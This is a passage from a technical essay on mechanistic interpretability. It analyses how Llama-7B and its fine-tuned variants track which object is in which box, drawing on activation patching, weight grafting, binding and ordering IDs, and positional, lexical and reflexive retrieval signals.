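To see whether the fine-tuned models still use the same circuit, Prakash and colleagues ablated everything except the 72 entries they had found in Llama-7B. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.97 in Vicuna-7B, 0.89 in Goat-7B and 0.88 in FLoat-7B. They also tested the larger circuits from Goat-7B and FLoat-7B in all four models.

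| Heads left active | Llama-7B | Vicuna-7B | Goat-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Llama-7B circuit (72) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Goat-7B circuit (175) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| FLoat-7B circuit (175) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

With only the original 72 entries active, arithmetic training adds 0.06 or 0.07 to the accuracy, less than half of the full gain of 0.16. The rest of the gain depends on other heads, perhaps partly because they interfere less after training. Llama-7B and Goat-7B differ by 0.04 when only the Goat-7B circuit is active. But Llama-7B and FLoat-7B still differ by 0.13 when only the FLoat-7B circuit is active, so reduced interference doesn't explain both improvements equally well.

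Prakash and colleagues repeated the object, label and position tests on the heads they had selected in Llama-7B. Groups A, B and C kept their functions in all three fine-tuned models, and Group D again responded to none of the tests. The position scores were similar in Vicuna-7B and Goat-7B and higher in FLoat-7B. Group A's object score rose in every fine-tuned model, by as much as 20% in Goat-7B. They concluded that the value fetchers had become better at using position to find the object.

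The object test can't establish that. In Goat-7B, the patched outputs come from value fetchers that Goat-7B's own position signal has guided. If that signal had improved and the fetchers had not, the fetchers would still have found the correct object more often, and the object score would have risen. The position test is more informative here, because Group A has to apply a patched position to the original list. Better value fetchers should therefore raise the position score too, and in Goat-7B it hardly changed. (Goat-7B may have more heads that carry position, which would weaken a patch of only the original five.)

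### Patching from one model into another

To find out which group was responsible for the improvement, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, which uses two models and one prompt instead of the usual one model and two prompts. Suppose the apple is in Box F, and Llama-7B wrongly answers "computer" while Goat-7B answers "apple". They then replace the outputs of one group of heads in Llama-7B with the outputs of the same heads in Goat-7B. If Llama-7B now answers "apple", the outputs from Goat-7B contained enough information to correct the mistake.

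In Groups A, B and C, they patched only the heads that had passed the test for the group's main function. In the Goat-7B circuit, these are 56 heads in Group A, 15 in B and 18 in C. They patched all of Group D, since its function is unknown. Patching Group A alone raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, whether the outputs came from Goat-7B or FLoat-7B. Patching Group B also produced a substantial gain. They report gains only for these two groups.

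The patches show that Llama-7B can use the fine-tuned models' outputs, even though fine-tuning could have changed how those models encode objects and positions. This kind of stable connection between parts is necessary for a modular account. The compatibility is less surprising than it would be between unrelated models, because Goat-7B and FLoat-7B both started from Llama-7B's weights.

Group A's result doesn't show that Group A itself improved. Its heads come last in the chain and write the answer, so their outputs include the benefit of any better signal they received. If arithmetic training had improved only Group B and left Group A's weights unchanged, Goat-7B's Group A heads would still find "apple" more often, and copying their outputs into Llama-7B would transfer the whole improvement. Nine of the Group A heads in the Goat-7B circuit are in the model's last layer, where patching is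 close to copying the finished answer.

The Group B result is better evidence that the parts are separable. Llama-7B's value fetchers (Group A), with their original weights, found the right object more often when they received Goat-7B's position signal, so at least some of the gain doesn't require changing them. The improvement may still have begun before Group B, whether in Group C, the MLPs or heads outside the circuit.

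A control could test whether the position signal causes the improvement. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares each patch with a patch of the same number of heads from outside the circuit, and with a patch from a prompt that has the same rule but different words. For the box task, Goat-7B could read a list with different objects and letters but with the queried object in the same place as in Llama-7B's list. If Group B's outputs from that run helped Llama-7B as much as before, the gain would come from the position signal.

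Patching in the other direction, from Llama-7B into Goat-7B, would also make sense because mixing two models can have effects of its own. *Represented but misread* (2026) patched internal states between base models and their fine-tuned versions. In one case, the base model scored −0.48 with the fine-tuned model's states, although the fine-tuned model itself scored only −0.04. A gain in Llama-7B might likewise overstate what the same signal contributes in Goat-7B. The result would be more convincing if replacing Goat-7B's Group B outputs with Llama-7B's lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

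### Exchanging weights instead of outputs

Testing whether Group A itself improved requires changing its weights while keeping its inputs the same. One could run Llama-7B on a prompt, record each Group A head's input, compute the head's output from that input with Goat-7B's weights, and continue the run with that output. The reverse test would give Goat-7B's inputs to heads with Llama-7B's weights. Together with the existing results, these tests would cover all four combinations of the two models' inputs and weights.

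| Weights in Group A | Inputs from Llama-7B | Inputs from Goat-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | The original model, at 0.66 | A gain would show that Group A receives better signals |
| Goat-7B | A gain would show that Group A itself improved | The cross-model patch, which recovers Goat-7B's accuracy |

The two missing results could also both be small. The new weights would then help only together with the new inputs, which would mean training had adapted Group A and the earlier stages to each other. That would be evidence that Group A can't be improved separately, even though the cross-model patch succeeds.

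Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, developed a method that could do much of this test. They point out that activation patching overwrites everything that came before the patched component, so it cannot distinguish a component that computes something new from one that passes on earlier results. Their method runs the base model but substitutes fine-tuned weights in chosen components at chosen tokens. They fine-tuned several models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in films. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token restored nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy, while using them at every other token restored almost none.

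Choosing the token at which to exchange weights is particularly useful for heads such as L11H23, which belong to different groups at different tokens. But for Group A, the weights can't be exchanged only at the final token. A head computes its keys and values from the object words, so the new key and value weights must be applied at those words too.

Exchanging weights between models can identify different components than patching activations does. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in Llama-3.2-3B and its instruction-tuned version, using an instruction to write in capital letters. Patching activations identified attention heads in the middle layers, while exchanging weights identified MLP neurons in early layers. Removing the highest-ranked heads seriously damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered little. Tracing the inputs of those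 heads backwards led to many of the same early neurons, so the heads apparently gathered a signal that training had created elsewhere.

The same could be true of Goat-7B, because cross-model patching covered only attention heads. If an MLP had sharpened the position signal before it reached Group B, both Group B and Group A would have looked improved.

### Larger circuits and changing groups

The circuits in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B are more than twice as large as the one in Llama-7B, and Prakash and colleagues describe them as approximately containing the Llama-7B circuit. Three quarters of the Llama-7B circuit's entries (54 of 72) are in the same group in each fine-tuned model.

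| Group | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | Shared with Llama-7B | FLoat-7B | Shared with Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 68 | 27 | 68 | 27 |
| B | 7 | 28 | 6 | 29 | 7 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 16 | 40 | 15 |
| D | 5 | 39 | 5 | 38 | 5 |

"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms" takes the larger circuits in the fine-tuned models as a sign that fine-tuning added components, but the search in those models began with larger pools of candidates. Before pruning, the four groups had 80, 30, 50 and 40 candidate heads, compared with 50, 10, 25 and 5 in Llama-7B. Group D could not have had more than five heads in Llama-7B, and pruning removed only one of its 40 candidates in Goat-7B and two in FLoat-7B. Its apparent growth may therefore be mostly due to the higher limit. Tracing Llama-7B again with the larger pools would show how much of the growth remains.

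The added heads are also harder to explain. In Llama-7B, 59 of the 72 entries passed the test for their group's main function, compared with only 89 of 175 in Goat-7B and 95 of 175 in FLoat-7B. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the larger circuits have precisely the same functions, but the test supports this for only about half of the entries in those circuits.

Removing Group A reduces performance less after arithmetic training. Without the 68 value fetchers in Group A, Goat-7B still scores 0.41 and FLoat-7B scores 0.51, compared with 0.19 for Llama-7B. Other heads must be able to supply the object, or start doing so once Group A is removed. Patching Group A can therefore recover the full improvement in Llama-7B even if the fine-tuned models also use other heads to retrieve objects.

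Some heads also change groups. Thirteen of Llama-7B's value fetchers are missing from Goat-7B's Group A, and five of those appear in its Group B. Only one of those five is in FLoat-7B's Group B.

| Llama-7B value fetcher | Attends most to the correct object in Llama-7B | Group in Goat-7B | Group in FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L14H13 | 2% | B | A |
| L15H13 | 73% | B | B |
| L15H18 | 65% | B | A |
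| L18H3 | 89% | B | A |
| L18H28 | 53% | B | A |

The attention scores come from the checks by Haklay and colleagues. L14H13 was never a convincing value fetcher, but the other four were among the five heads that did best across all three checks. If the labels are right, most of Llama-7B's cleanest value fetchers became position transmitters in Goat-7B. In FLoat-7B, which was trained on the same arithmetic, three of those four remained value fetchers.

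A change in how the heads were sorted is a more likely explanation than a change in their role. A head can meet the definitions of both groups. An early value fetcher that copies "apple" to the final token affects the answer directly, and it could also affect the queries of later value fetchers so that they attend to "apple" in the list. Yet no head appears in both groups in any of the three models, which suggests that the procedure assigned each head to only one group.

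The size of the pools probably matters too. The published lists seem to run from the strongest effect to the weakest, although Prakash and colleagues don't say so. The five heads are 11th, 13th, 16th, 23rd and 24th in Goat-7B's Group B list, and L15H13 is 12th in FLoat-7B's. None of them would have been included in Llama-7B's pool, which was limited to ten heads. Llama-7B's value fetchers could therefore have had the same influence on later queries without being considered for Group B. The higher limit can't explain why Goat-7B and FLoat-7B differ, since it was the same for both, but small differences could determine whether a head near the cut-off was included.

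Checking what L18H3 attends to in Goat-7B would help show whether its role has changed. The role is the same if the head still attends to "apple" and writes "apple", but different if it now attends to the letter in the question and passes on a position. Sorting the heads again on random subsets of the prompts would show how stable the groups are within one model. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) similarly compares circuits across random partitions of a task's data.

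### Newer comparisons

Later studies also find that fine-tuned models keep many of the original heads and add others. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared circuits for mathematics problems before and after several kinds of training. After distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, about two thirds of the original heads remained active and many new ones appeared. Supervised training added heads that mostly stayed, while reinforcement learning added relatively few and later removed those that didn't help.

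The new heads were not always useful. Disabling some of them lowered a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on one competition from 26.6% to 16.6%, but disabling the new heads in the 7-billion-parameter version raised its score on the same competition from 43.3% to 46.6%. A head's presence in the circuit after training therefore doesn't show that it is responsible for the improvement.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) studied mathematical tasks that the base models did badly, whereas Llama-7B was already well above chance on the box task. Fine-tuning produced new circuits and changed the connections between components more than the components themselves. The groups in the box circuit are defined by connections, so a head that fetches the same object as before could enter Group B only because later heads began to use its output.

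The improvement may also be confined to a small part of the heads' output. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), patching the directions the researchers had expected to matter raised a base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Patching the directions in which the base and fine-tuned models differed most raised it to 73.0%, and 16 such directions recovered 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. A similar analysis of Group B could show whether its improvement lies in the position signal or in something else its heads carry.

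Training only selected components is a more direct test of separate improvement. Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, used DCM to find heads and neurons that favour correct steps in mathematical reasoning, then updated only those. Updating 1.59% of Gemma-2-2B's components raised its accuracy from 41.1% to 52.5%, compared with 53.2% when the same training could change any component. With the better of two methods for choosing training examples, the restricted and unrestricted versions differed by at most 1.2 percentage points in all four models, and neither changed any general benchmark by more than 2 points. Training the selected components was therefore enough to produce most of the gain, but restricting training to them brought little benefit. The paper did not test an equal number of random components for comparison.

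For the box task, one could train only Group A's weights in one copy of Llama-7B and only Group B's in another. If the groups can be improved separately, the first copy should get better at fetching the object from a position supplied by the original model, and the second should supply better positions to the original Group A. Training the same number of randomly chosen heads at similar depths in a third copy would show whether the choice of group mattered.

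## Evidence from internal vectors: position, label and object signals combined

Training one group of heads at a time would test the modular account only if heads are the right units. The model might separate position, label and object into different directions in the residual stream, with many heads writing along one direction and some heads writing along several. Position could then be a separate part of the mechanism even if no set of heads handled position alone, because one could change the residual stream vector along the position direction without changing the rest of it.

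### Binding IDs

Suppose a prompt says that Alice is in the capital of France and Bob is in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand, not France. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that models do this with binding IDs, which work like matching tags. The vectors at "Alice" and "France" carry tag 0, and those at "Bob" and "Thailand" carry tag 1. When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country with Bob's tag.

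In their account, the model simply adds the tag to its representation of the word:

vector at "Bob" = f_E(Bob) + b_E(1)

vector at "Thailand" = f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1)

Here f stands for the word and b for the tag, with E for entities (the people) and A for attributes (the countries). The two tag vectors can differ, as long as the model treats them as a match.

If this is right, it should be possible to swap the tags without changing the words. Feng and Steinhardt tried this in LLaMA-30B, a larger model from the same family as Llama-7B. They averaged the vectors of countries in second place over 500 samples and subtracted the average for countries in first place. The particular countries cancel out, leaving the difference between the two tags. They added this difference to the vector at "France" and subtracted it from the one at "Thailand".

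| Change to the vectors | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length, countries only | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The accuracies are based on comparing only the two capitals, so damaging the tags would have lowered them to about 0.5. A fall to nearly zero means the model now connects Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping both sets of tags restores the original pairs, as the formula predicts.

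The tags also work in prompts other than the ones they came from. On a version of the task with three pairs, accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own tags, 0.80 with tags from a task about favourite foods, and 0.30 with no tags. A tag can therefore be separated from the words it marks, which no experiment has shown for the groups of heads. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a stricter version of the swap that estimates the tags on half of the entities and tests them on the other half.

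Models also use methods other than binding IDs. In a multiple-choice task, Tulu-13B apparently stored each option's letter together with its text. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the vectors at the ends of the options with those from a prompt with the two letters swapped. The tokens at those positions were the same in both prompts, yet the replacement almost completely changed which letter the model gave.

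### Ordering IDs

A tag could be an arbitrary mark or the item's place in the list. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for tags that encode place in the list, which they call ordering IDs. They used the seven-box prompts of Prakash and colleagues and Llama2-7B, the successor to Llama-7B. They collected the vector at the letter in the question from 1,000 prompts and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. In the middle layers, most clearly in layer 8, the vectors were arranged along one direction in order of the box's place in the list.

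They then edited the vector along that direction. In simplified form, the edit is

x* = x + n s u,

where u is the ordering direction, s is the size of one step and n is the number of steps. (The full formula also amplifies the position already in the vector.) In one example, the list was the coffee, the stone, the map, the coat, the string, the watch and the meat, and the question was about the first box.

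| Steps added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted answer | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Actual answer | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

In the three examples that Dai and colleagues publish for the box task, 15 of the 18 answers are the predicted object and the other three are objects next to it. The published examples may be favourable ones, but the averages show the same pattern. For instance, adding three steps made the fourth object the most common answer. The three misses suggest that positions lie along a continuous scale and that an edit can land too close to the next item.

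The scale measures order, not distance in words. When Dai and colleagues put filler text of different lengths before the list, the value along the ordering direction was almost uncorrelated with the filler's length. Feng and Steinhardt had already altered the position information in the attention layers until the two people appeared to have traded places in the text, and the answers hardly changed. Both results agree with the earlier tests on Group B in Llama-7B, where unrelated text at the start made little difference.

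An ordering ID mainly encodes the order in which things appear, so it is not quite the same as a binding ID. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the prompts to mention the apple and Box E without putting one in the other, the ordering values of the object and the box still correlated strongly, only slightly less than before. A model that uses the ordering direction for binding therefore relies on related things appearing in the same order.

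Dai and colleagues found the same kind of direction in Llama3-8B, in models from the Qwen1.5 and Pythia families, and in FLoat-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B. FLoat-7B is the closest link to the original circuit, because it contains most of the same heads in the same groups. The location also fits the circuit, because Group C works at the letter in the question, which Group B attends to, and should produce an ordering ID there.

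### Lookbacks and the four groups

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes how a model could use ordering IDs to fetch an answer. In a lookback, the model copies one piece of information to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token, called the address, sits beside some content, called the payload. The copy at the later token is called the pointer. When the pointer matches the address, attention brings the payload to the later token. The pointer supplies the attention head's query, the address its key and the payload its value.

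The experiments tested Llama-3-70B on short stories. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. On this account, the model finds the answer in two lookbacks. The binding lookback uses the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup to find the ordering ID of the drink, "second". The answer lookback then uses "second" to fetch the word "coffee".

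To separate the two, the researchers took a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They patched the final token's vector from this story into the original one. After layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the patch carried the word itself. Between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer", which is not the right answer to either story. The patch there carried "first", and the model looked up the first drink in the original story. Patching only a small subspace, selected with DCM, had the same effects. The test uses the same logic as the position test and calls for the same caution, because with only two drinks a damaged signal could also produce "beer", though probably not so regularly.

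The sequence from Group B to Group A also goes from position to content. In the box prompt, the steps and groups might correspond as follows.

| Step | Heads that may do it | Support for the match |
|---|---|---|
| "apple" and the earlier "F" each receive the ordering ID "first" | None known at "apple"; possibly Group D at "F" | A guess |
| The "F" in the question matches the earlier "F" and fetches "first" | Group C | Attention patterns and the position test |
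| "First" moves to the final "the" | Group B | Attention patterns and the position test |
| "First" at the final "the" matches "first" at "apple" and fetches "apple" | Group A | Attention patterns and the object test, but only for some heads |

The whole mapping is inferred from where each group works and what it seems to carry. It is weakest for Group D, because the position test showed no sign that Group D writes a position, and half of the position heads in Group C come too early in the model to receive one from it.

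The two mechanisms also differ in where the binding lookback happens. In the stories, the drink comes after the character and the container, so the vector at "coffee" can hold the ordering IDs of both, and attention from the final token can match them there. In the box prompt, "apple" comes before "F", so the letters have to be matched at the "F" in the question before the result moves to the final token. Groups B and C may therefore be separate stages partly because of the word order.

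The mapping also points to a gap in the original circuit. Group A can find "apple" by its place in the list only if something has written that place into the vector at "apple", but none of the 72 entries works at an object in the list. The heads or MLPs that write the place must therefore be outside the circuit. Mean ablation of those heads would not have revealed the gap if the average was taken separately at each token position, because the third object is at the same position in every prompt and the average output there would still contain "third". The circuit's faithfulness of 1.00 is therefore compatible with a missing group that numbers the objects.

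### Three ways to find the answer

The evidence for ordering IDs comes from lists of two to seven items. *Mixing Mechanisms* tested lists of up to 20 and proposed that models combine three signals:

- *Positional:* find the item at the same place in the list as the queried word.
- *Lexical:* find the item that contains the queried word itself.
- *Reflexive:* follow a pointer that leads directly to the answer word.

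The reflexive mechanism helps when the answer comes first in its item. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain "tea", which comes later, so the model can't answer a question about who loves tea by matching "tea" at "Tim". But it can copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model retrieves the pointer from there, and the final token uses it to attend back to "Tim".

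The researchers designed pairs of prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the alternate prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They replaced the whole last-token vector in the original prompt with the one from the alternate prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

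| Signal in the patch | What it finds in the original list | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional: "second" | the second item | jam |
| Lexical: "Ann" | the item with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive: a pointer to "pie" | the word "pie" | pie |
| None of these | Tim's item, as before | tea |

Both prompts contain the same words, so every signal has something to match. The original label test did not meet this condition because its alternate question asked about a box that was not in the alternate list.

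"Pie" is also the correct answer to the alternate prompt, so the patch might have carried the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To check, the researchers replaced "pie" in the alternate prompt with "cod", which isn't in the original. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the same layer, but it did when they patched the next layer, where the model has already fetched the answer. The earlier vector therefore held a pointer, which doesn't work when its target is missing from the prompt. The second result also shows that the model can name a word that isn't in the prompt.

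### Results across models and tasks

With 20 items in Gemma-2-2B, the positional signal almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last item. When it pointed to the middle of the list, the model gave the object at exactly the patched position in only about 20% of cases. Many of the other answers were nearby objects, so the signal still narrowed the range of likely answers. The lexical and reflexive signals were more precise, since each favoured a single item.

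Word order within an item affected whether the model used the lexical or the reflexive signal. The model relied mainly on the lexical signal when the answer came last in its item, and relied on the reflexive signal when the answer came first, as in the Llama-7B box prompt. It used both when items had three words and the answer was in the middle.

The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters: three Gemma-2 models, four Qwen2.5 models and two Llama-3.1 models. The researchers tested all nine on two tasks, one about boxes and one about musicians. They tested only Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten tasks, so the evidence that the mixture is common is broader across models than across tasks. The strength of each signal also varied, and in the Qwen family position had more influence in the larger models.

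These percentages come from tests in which the researchers made the three signals point to different items. In an ordinary prompt, all three point to the same item, and when the researchers made position agree with one of the other two, the model consistently chose the item they shared. A signal that determines the model's choice in 20% of the conflicting cases in the middle of a list could still contribute a good deal to correct answers there.

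### How well the combined model fits

To measure the mixture, the researchers wrote a formula for the score of each item i:

score_i = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] 1(i = i_L) + w_ref[i_R] 1(i = i_R)

The positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to the places i_P, i_L and i_R, respectively. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on the place. The other two terms each add a bonus to one item, and the size of the bonus also depends on the place. With 20 items, there are 8,000 combinations of the three places. The researchers ran 150 patches for each combination, averaged the model's probabilities, and fitted the weights on 70% of the results.

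The fit score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 would be a perfect match. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B on the music task, by the answer's place within its item.

| Signals in the formula | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
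| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, exact place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every item equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

*Mixing Mechanisms* describes the first row as 95% agreement. This figure measures the similarity between averaged probabilities, not the share of individual answers the formula predicts. The fit is still very good, and nearly as good as that of a version that used the model's own measured position scores instead of the bell curve (0.96 to 0.98).

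The paper contrasts its formula with the "prevailing view", which puts all the probability on the exact position. That comparison understates the role of position, because the prevailing view scores below 0.5 mostly for allowing no blurring. A blurred position signal alone reaches 0.69 to 0.84. In Qwen2.5-7B, it reaches 0.78 to 0.86 on the same task, against 0.92 to 0.94 for all three signals. Removing position lowers the fit to 0.61–0.71 in every setting with published numbers. The other signals clearly contribute, but in Qwen2.5-7B they look more like corrections to a mechanism that relies mainly on position.

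The formula adds the three terms, which suits a modular account because each signal's effect would then be independent of the others. The measured scores depart from this somewhat. When the lexical signal pointed close to the positional one, the lexical effect grew and the positional effect shrank. When the lexical signal pointed close to the reflexive one, the lexical effect shrank. The formula omits these interactions and still reaches a fit of about 0.95, which suggests that they are modest. The signals therefore come near to Simon's weaker standard, which allows weak links between parts.

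### Why the middle of a list is harder

The model seems to encode middle positions less distinctly. Simple classifiers trained to read an item's position from the model's vectors could easily separate the first and last items, but the middle ones overlapped. The overlap grew as lists became longer.

This is what one would expect if places lie along a scale, as Dai and colleagues found. Fitting 20 places into roughly the same range as seven brings neighbours closer together. An item in the middle can be confused with neighbours on both sides, while an item at the end has neighbours on only one. This is only a partial explanation because it leaves open why the model doesn't use a wider range or more directions for longer lists.

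Longer lists also contain more words, so the researchers padded the shorter ones with filler sentences until they were as long as a 20-item list. The results changed only slightly, so the number of items matters more than the number of words. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first item, and the lexical signal weakened.

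### Lexical and label, reflexive and object

The lexical mechanism is similar to the label function because both use the identity of the queried word, such as "Ann" or the letter on a box, to find the answer. *Mixing Mechanisms* found a strong lexical signal when the answer came after the queried word. The box prompts used with Llama-7B put the answer before the queried word, which makes a direct lexical match impossible. The lexical results therefore don't show that Llama-7B has a label function for this prompt, and its missing label group isn't evidence against a label function in general.

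The reflexive mechanism is easier to confuse with the object function, because both lead to the same word. A head with the object function carries the word "cup" itself, whereas a reflexive signal carries only a pointer to "cup" and has no effect if "cup" is not in the list. In the object test, the target was not in the original list. Group A passed this test, so its heads carry the word itself rather than a pointer to it.

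For the same reason, none of the three original tests could have detected a reflexive pointer. Their alternate prompts used different objects from the original, so a pointer to "cup" would have had no matching object. Group B could carry such pointers along with positions, and some of the heads without a known function could carry only pointers.

Evidence from Gemma-2-2B makes this a serious possibility. When the answer came first in its item, the model depended on attention from the queried word to the same word in the list. Blocking attention to that word and the token after it in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came second, blocking attention from the queried word to every entity in the list left accuracy at 90%. Group C's heads in Llama-7B make the link that was essential when the answer came first, attending from the letter in the question to the same letter in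 the list. They could be collecting a pointer to the object there as well as its position.

### Whether Llama-7B tracks mainly by position

*Mixing Mechanisms* leaves the position result for Llama-7B standing but makes it less complete. Patching Group B could move the answer to the same place in a different list, which a reflexive pointer can't explain. Position therefore has a real effect, but it is less certain that position is the main signal, because no other signal in the patch competed with it. Gemma-2-2B relied on position alone when the words that the other signals pointed to were missing from the original prompt, and the Llama-7B test used only prompts of this kind.

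A reflexive signal could also help explain why the test never scored above 0.38. The five patched heads supplied a new position, but the unpatched heads at the final token may still have held a pointer to the original object. The result would be the same if they held the original position instead, as suggested earlier.

A new pair of prompts could distinguish these possibilities. The original prompt would put the apple in Box F, the computer in Box Q, the document in Box X and the map in Box H, and ask about Box F. The alternate prompt would put the computer in Box F, the map in Box X, the apple in Box Q and the document in Box H, and ask about Box X. If Group B carries a positional signal, patching it would change the answer to "computer". A reflexive signal would change it to "map" and a label signal to "document", while an answer of "apple" would mean that patching had no effect. Replacing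 "map" in the alternate prompt with a word from outside the original list would show whether an answer of "map" came from a pointer or from the object itself. The same test on the heads with no known function would show whether they carry pointers.

In Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, the positional signal gradually weakened in the middle of the list as lists grew from 3 items to 20. Seven boxes are more than the two or three at which position alone works well, but far fewer than 20, so Llama-7B may rely on position for the first and last boxes and on a mixture of signals for the others. Prakash and colleagues report a single accuracy for all seven places. Separating the results by place would show whether patching Group B works best at the ends, as the results from the newer models suggest.

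### Subspaces inside heads

Each attention head reads from some directions of the residual stream and writes to others, so descriptions of vectors and heads partly overlap. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, examined what heads read in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model lists of nine objects and boxes and asked which box held a given object. Nine heads attended to the correct box in at least 30% of cases.

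To find the part of a head's attention that depends on order, they compared the head's query q with the keys k of boxes at the matching place and at other places:

ΔC = E[q kᵀ | same place] − E[q kᵀ | different place]

The subtraction should cancel anything unrelated to place, and the strongest directions in what remains form the order subspace. A similar comparison between the box of the queried object and the box that would have been correct for a different question gives the lexical subspace. The order subspace usually had two or three dimensions and the lexical subspace nine or ten.

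Lee and colleagues found the order and lexical subspaces inside the same heads. Swapping either the order parts or the lexical parts of two boxes' keys moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other one. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. A head's attention can therefore depend on both position and label, so sorting heads into position heads and label heads would misdescribe such a head.

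This result is weaker evidence against the original groups than it first appears, because the object, label and position tests patched what heads write, whereas Lee and colleagues changed what heads match. A value fetcher could use two signals to find the right object and still write only the object. Group A would then have a single output function, but its connection with Group B would carry more than a position signal. In the Llama-7B prompts, the second signal could be reflexive but not lexical, because the object comes before the letter.

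A single subspace may also mix features. Lee and colleagues also trained small single heads on an artificial task with two known features. The method recovered both features correctly when a head had enough dimensions for them, but heads with too few represented them in overlapping dimensions. The method also requires researchers to choose the features in advance, so it can confirm that a head distinguishes order but not that the head itself organizes information by order. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), for example, studies contexts in which each entity has several attributes, so a single list position would not be enough to identify the answer. It looks for two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation.

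### What vector evidence leaves open

Patching the residual stream replaces everything that earlier heads and MLPs have written at that token. It can show that a position signal is present, but not which of those components produced it. Dai and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanism that creates the ordering subspace or the circuit that uses it. *Mixing Mechanisms* patched the full vector at the last token, so the three signals it reports could come from three groups of heads, from one group, or from heads throughout the model.

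A subspace can therefore be shared and still depend on a few specialised heads. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) cites such a case, in which a transformer trained on symbolic programs learned to use the residual stream as addressable memory. Specialised attention heads moved information between tokens. Feng and Steinhardt likewise speculate that certain heads compare binding IDs, since attention heads compare query and key vectors. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* looks for binding IDs in the queries and keys of selected heads.

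For Llama-7B, one could measure how much of the position signal comes from the published groups. The vector x at a token is the sum of the initial embedding x_0, the outputs o_h of all the earlier heads and the outputs m_l of all the earlier MLPs. Its value along the ordering direction u therefore splits exactly:

u · x = u · x_0 + Σ_h u · o_h + Σ_l u · m_l

It is useful to measure how each term changes when the answer moves, for example, from the first place to the third. If Group B's seven heads produced most of the change at the final token, the head group and the position subspace would be the same component described in two ways. If the change came from hundreds of small contributions, the subspace would be the better unit, and Group B would be only a list of its largest contributors. If the MLPs produced a large share, the heads would be only partly responsible for the signal attributed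 to them in the position test.

Heads can contribute to a signal without being necessary for it, so the measurement would need a removal test. One could subtract the ordering component from Group B's outputs alone, then from the outputs of all the other heads at the final token, and compare how much accuracy falls in each case. Unlike ablating whole heads, this would leave any pointers or other signals from the same heads in place.

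## Whether the same groups appear in other models and harder tasks

All of these measurements would concern Llama-7B, an old model, and prompts in which nothing ever moves. A result about its groups of heads could carry over to other models and tasks in three senses:

- *The same heads.* A head with a given layer and number keeps its job. This makes sense between two tasks in one model, or between a model and its fine-tuned versions, which share three quarters of Llama-7B's circuit. It makes no sense between unrelated models, because one could renumber the heads in a layer without changing what the model computes.
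- *The same groups.* The heads differ, but they still divide into sets that work at matching tokens, read from matching places and carry the same kind of information.
- *The same steps.* The model first finds a place and then uses it to fetch an object, whichever components do the work.

Any model that works in steps has some heads active at each step, so evidence for the third claim can easily look like evidence for the second.

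### Swapping the contents of two boxes

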